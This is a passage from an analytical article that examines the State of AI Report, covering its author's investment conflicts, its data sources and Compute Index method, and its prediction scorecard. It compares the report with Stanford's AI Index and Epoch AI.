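Benaich's implicit defence is that investing lets him see things other writers can't. Start-ups rarely publish their revenue or failed experiments, and an investor hears about both. He writes that he is seeing "first hand" at Profluent how better predictions of the way molecules interact improve the choice of designs for laboratory tests. This could be valuable information, but he gives no figures, so the reader has to take his word for it. Private knowledge also tends to reach the public selectively. An investor can report that a company's technology is working, but reporting that it is failing could harm the company, break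 a confidence and reduce the value of his own shares.

### Europe, defence and security

Benaich's financial interests also bear on his political arguments. In the 2026 essay he argues that hosting a data centre doesn't give Europe control over the models inside it. He wants sustained spending on researchers, computing power, energy and successive generations of models, so that essential work could continue if the United States cut off access. Air Street Capital invests in Europe as well as America, and it lists security and defence among its fields, including expertise in drones, weapons and European military innovation. More European spending on home-grown AI would probably help some of the companies it has invested in.

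The argument has good independent support, since the suspension of two Anthropic models in June showed that the danger of a cut-off was real. Many people with no money in start-ups also share Benaich's criticism of Europe's energy prices and planning rules. But he doesn't mention his firm's European or defence investments beside this argument, although he does so for his robotics companies. He also doesn't mention that Air Street invests in security when he dismisses as "silly" the fear that new AI models would make cybersecurity companies irrelevant.

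A stricter remedy would be to sell the shares, as Hogarth agreed to do with some of his when he joined the British government. A venture capitalist couldn't do that and stay in business, but Benaich could publish a dated list of his holdings with each edition and mark every slide that mentions one of them. This would take a research assistant perhaps a day.

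## How its data and forecasts compare with the AI Index and Epoch AI

Two other free sources cover many of the same topics as the State of AI Report. Stanford University has published the AI Index, an annual statistical report, since 2017, and the research group Epoch AI releases datasets and estimates year-round. No investor runs either of them, but both have had support from AI companies.

### Who produces them and who pays

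The AI Index comes from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. A small staff compiles it under a steering committee of academics and people from industry, with much the same chapters every year. Like Benaich, the staff rely largely on other people's measurements. The technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), most in about a page each. They include tests of tax and legal work and FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. Benaich would pick the few results he finds most interesting, so the AI Index is the better place to look up a particular test.

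Earlier editions of the AI Index thanked Google and OpenAI as supporting partners. The steering committee of the 2024 edition included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. People with a large financial interest in AI have helped oversee the AI Index too, though none of them controls it as Benaich controls the State of AI Report.

Epoch AI, a non-profit founded in 2022, does more of the measuring itself. Its researchers test new models, estimate the size of data centres and commission opinion polls. It raised over ten million dollars in 2025, and much of its earlier money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds research on the dangers of AI. Epoch AI also sells advice. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) advertises this service alongside a statement that leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind trust its work.

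Epoch AI's most serious conflict of interest concerned FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. The contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. On disclosure, this was worse than anything on record about Benaich, who has stated in his decks since at least 2021 that he invests in companies they cite. But Epoch AI later tested the released version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, against the 25% or so that OpenAI had announced. The model versions and computing power differed, so the scores don't contradict each other, but Epoch AI probably wouldn't have published the lower score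 if it had been afraid of its funder.

| | State of AI Report | AI Index | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Benaich | Stanford staff and a steering committee | Research staff, who sign their work |
| Money | Presumably Air Street Capital | Stanford and outside supporters | Donations, commissioned work and advice |
| Method | Selection and commentary, with some original data | Yearly statistics, mostly from outside data | Its own tests and estimates |
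| Frequency | Every October | Usually every spring | About once a week |
| Data access | Slides, some tables and a file of all forecasts | Report and data files | Datasets, with code for some studies |
| Best use | An overview of the year with an investor's opinion | Comparing years and countries | Checking a number on computing power, cost or capability |

Epoch AI publishes more often than the annual State of AI Report. Its *Data Insights* added ten short studies between 18 September and 3 December 2026, seven of them after that year's State of AI Report came out. Anyone who wants a current figure in March, for example, will usually do better with Epoch AI.

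### Where the 47% figure comes from

Most of the numbers in the State of AI Report come from other organisations. In the 2026 launch essay, for example, Benaich credits Epoch AI with the estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark has fallen by 47% each quarter since 2023. At that rate, something that cost $100 at the start of a year would cost about $7.90 at the end, or about one-thirteenth as much.

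The estimate comes from Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*. The economist Tabarrok (2026) shared it on his blog, in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, two weeks before the deck appeared. Epoch AI took five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, and calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates. At the end of January 2025, a new OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Epoch AI's summary and Tabarrok both call the earlier model o3, but the model OpenAI released on that date was the smaller o3-mini.

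Rates of decline varied widely around the average. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that costs fell by 39–43% a quarter on games and 50–52% on mathematics. Costs fell fastest, at 66% a quarter, just after a model first reached a given score, and half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market and that readers shouldn't treat the numbers as exact. In a comment under their article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall.

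Benaich mentions two of the limits, the five benchmarks and the fixed score. But he also says that the fall "makes more work economical to delegate", and exam questions and chess puzzles are weak evidence about the cost of delegated work. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices to show how much the measured fall depends on the method. Prices fell by about 10% a year before adjusting for quality and by about 52% after. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the yearly price trend by 0.49 log points, two-thirds the size of the quality-adjusted fall.

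These results don't refute Epoch AI's estimate, because customers who use ever cheaper models for the same task save money, while those who always buy the newest model for harder work may not. Other estimates of how fast the price of reaching a fixed score falls also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at five- to tenfold a year, and an earlier study, Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, found ninefold to 900-fold, depending on the test and the score. Benaich quoted his source correctly, but his sentence omits both this range and the difference between the two kinds of customer.

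### What the Compute Index counts

The Compute Index, with its counts of chips in papers and in clusters, is the report's main original dataset.

Zeta Alpha searches for "open source" AI papers, presumably meaning papers that are free to read, and counts those that cite the use of a particular chip. It tracks Nvidia's chips and those of competitors, with six start-ups combined into one group. According to the notes to the State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026), the count for 2026 stops on 1 September, and the last four months of the year's total are a projection.

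Suppose 300 of 1,000 papers name a chip, and 270 of those name one of Nvidia's. Nvidia's share of the papers that name a chip is 90%, but its share of all the papers could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the other 700 used its chips, to 97%, if all of them did. The true share is probably near the top of that range, because Nvidia's chips are the usual choice in universities, but the count can't establish this. The claim that "90% of research uses Nvidia" also gives a student's paper that used one chip the same weight as a company's that used ten thousand, and it leaves out work that companies never publish.

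Nvidia's position looks much weaker in another Compute Index chart, which adds up the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have contracted for, in gigawatts of power. Nvidia accounts for about 11 of 42 gigawatts, or 27%, and for only a tenth of Anthropic's total. Its real share could be much higher, because most of these figures are ceilings on future deliveries and the chart leaves out deals that don't state a number of gigawatts. Still, the 90% figure doesn't measure Nvidia's hold on the leading laboratories.

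The weakest part is a June 2025 chart that links chips to research topics. A language model labelled 6,356 papers by topic, and the chart kept any pairing of a chip and a topic with at least three papers but dropped topics where a chip's share was close to the average. According to the notes, the results show "clear skews", but with groups as small as three papers and near-average results removed, the chart would show skews even if researchers chose their chips at random.

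### Clusters

The cluster data is compiled more carefully. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026) gives a source for most entries and marks chips as deployed, installing or announced. National supercomputers have exact published counts, such as 23,536 chips for JUPITER in Germany. For companies, Benaich's team uses the best estimate it can find. Many of the largest numbers are for planned chips. South Korea's 260,000 is an announced total for the whole country, and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN has a first phase of 18,000 and a ceiling of 600,000.

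Companies that disclose more also look bigger in the index. The big cloud providers don't say how many chips they rent out, so most of their machines are missing from it. Meta has only 49,152 Nvidia Hopper chips in the index, although Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that the company would own 350,000 H100s, the main Hopper chip, by the end of that year.

Epoch AI covers some of the same clusters and converts different chips into H100 equivalents. Its *Trends in AI* estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The Compute Index lists 550,000 newer chips there, based on a post by Elon Musk. Each of those chips has roughly two and a half times the computing power of an H100, which gives a total of about 1.4 million H100s, so the two sources agree fairly well.

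The common unit matters more for chips that Nvidia didn't make, because the Compute Index's cluster charts leave them out. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and more computing power than all of Colossus 2. Epoch AI also compares American and Chinese sites, and its *Our latest work* puts a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The Compute Index is more useful for finding a particular national or European machine, since it lists many that are too small to matter in a global total.

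### The prediction scorecard

Neither the AI Index nor Epoch AI has an equivalent of the State of AI Report's prediction scorecard. Benaich has kept the scorecard since 2018, and the report's accuracy page presents it by year and topic.

| Forecasts made in | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | Half-credit hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 59 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% |
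| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| All years | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The strict rate counts only full hits, while the half-credit rate also counts each partial hit as half a hit. The 2025 forecasts have the lowest strict rate of any year.

According to the accuracy page, Benaich, an investor, is better at predicting technology and companies than deals and governments. Up to 2024, his industry forecasts scored 75% and his investment forecasts 38%, with half credit for partly correct ones. But there were only ten industry forecasts and four investment forecasts. If one of the investment misses had been a hit, the investment score would have been 63%. The only industry forecast from 2025 was a miss, which lowers the industry score to 68%.

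Benaich admits that grading his own forecasts involves judgment, and he publishes a reason for every verdict, so outsiders can check them. In the full list, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), at least five of the 33 hits look too generous:

| Year made | What the forecast required | Reason given for the hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The first model with 10 trillion parameters | Microsoft demonstrated that it could train models of up to 32 trillion |
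| 2021 | AI agents that beat humans in large, rich games, using transformers | Two models made progress in this direction |
| 2021 | A model that matches the best image-recognition score with a tenth of the parameters | A model with about a fifth of the parameters almost matched it |
| 2023 | An AI-generated song in the top 10 of a major American chart or on a Spotify hits list | A song from before the forecast, and another that reached number 27 in Germany |
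| 2023 | A large AI company acquires or builds a company making chips to run models | Reports of fundraising, and cloud companies designing their own chips |

The site defines a partial as a forecast that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. Regrading these five as partials would lower the strict rate to 41% and the half-credit rate to 54%. A note beside the last of the five says that the 2024 deck "broadened" the wording to "acquires or builds", although the accuracy page says that nobody ever edits the original wording.

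Benaich can also be strict in grading his own predictions. In 2018 he and Hogarth predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the trade war between America and China. They marked the prediction as a miss a year later, and the grade has not changed, even though chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

### What a hit rate leaves out

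A hit rate means little unless we know how likely each forecast was to come true. Benaich argues that most of his are long shots, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. The one outside check is Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), in which 31 users of the forecasting site expected the authors to judge about four of that year's eight forecasts true. The authors judged five true. The users evidently gave the average forecast about an even chance, though they were voting a month or more after publication and may have expected lenient grades.

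Benaich could settle the matter by giving each forecast a probability. Suppose two people each make ten forecasts, and five of each person's come true. One gave every forecast a 50% chance and the other 90%. Their hit rates are the same, but the second person was badly overconfident. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The first person scores 0.25 and the second 0.41. Numerical forecasts can also let readers see how wrong people were. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the scores that survey participants expected on several benchmarks with the actual results.

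The Batch thought most of the 2025 forecasts were matters of course. As written, they clearly weren't, since only two of the ten came fully true. But seven were at least partly right, so The Batch had a point about the trends behind them.

The forecast about data centres shows how much wording matters. Benaich predicted that opposition to them would sweep the United States and sway "certain midterm/gubernatorial elections in 2026". He graded the forecast partial in October, before the vote, because the opposition had spread but its effect on the results was unknown. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* now lists it first, though it explains that the grade was only partial.

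On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). These results strongly support Benaich's view of public opinion, but whether his forecast came true depends on whether local ballot measures count as midterm elections. If only contests between candidates count, someone would have to show that data centres changed who won, and the forecast includes neither a specific race nor a standard of evidence. A forecast giving a 70% chance that voters would pass at least 20 local restrictions would have been easy to grade the next day.

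Even so, very few investors or journalists publish a complete list of their forecasts, and fewer still explain the wrong ones. Benaich has written post-mortems on two failed forecasts from 2024, about humanoid robots and Apple's on-device AI. On the accuracy page he lists three common causes of error: being too early, underestimating how far an exciting story can drive investment, and spotting the right trend but naming the wrong company. The humanoid forecast illustrates the second, because investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion in the year he expected it to trail off.

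The nine forecasts for 2027 vary as much as the earlier ones in how easily they can be checked. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases by AI agents, which anyone will be able to check. The full text of another is "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI.
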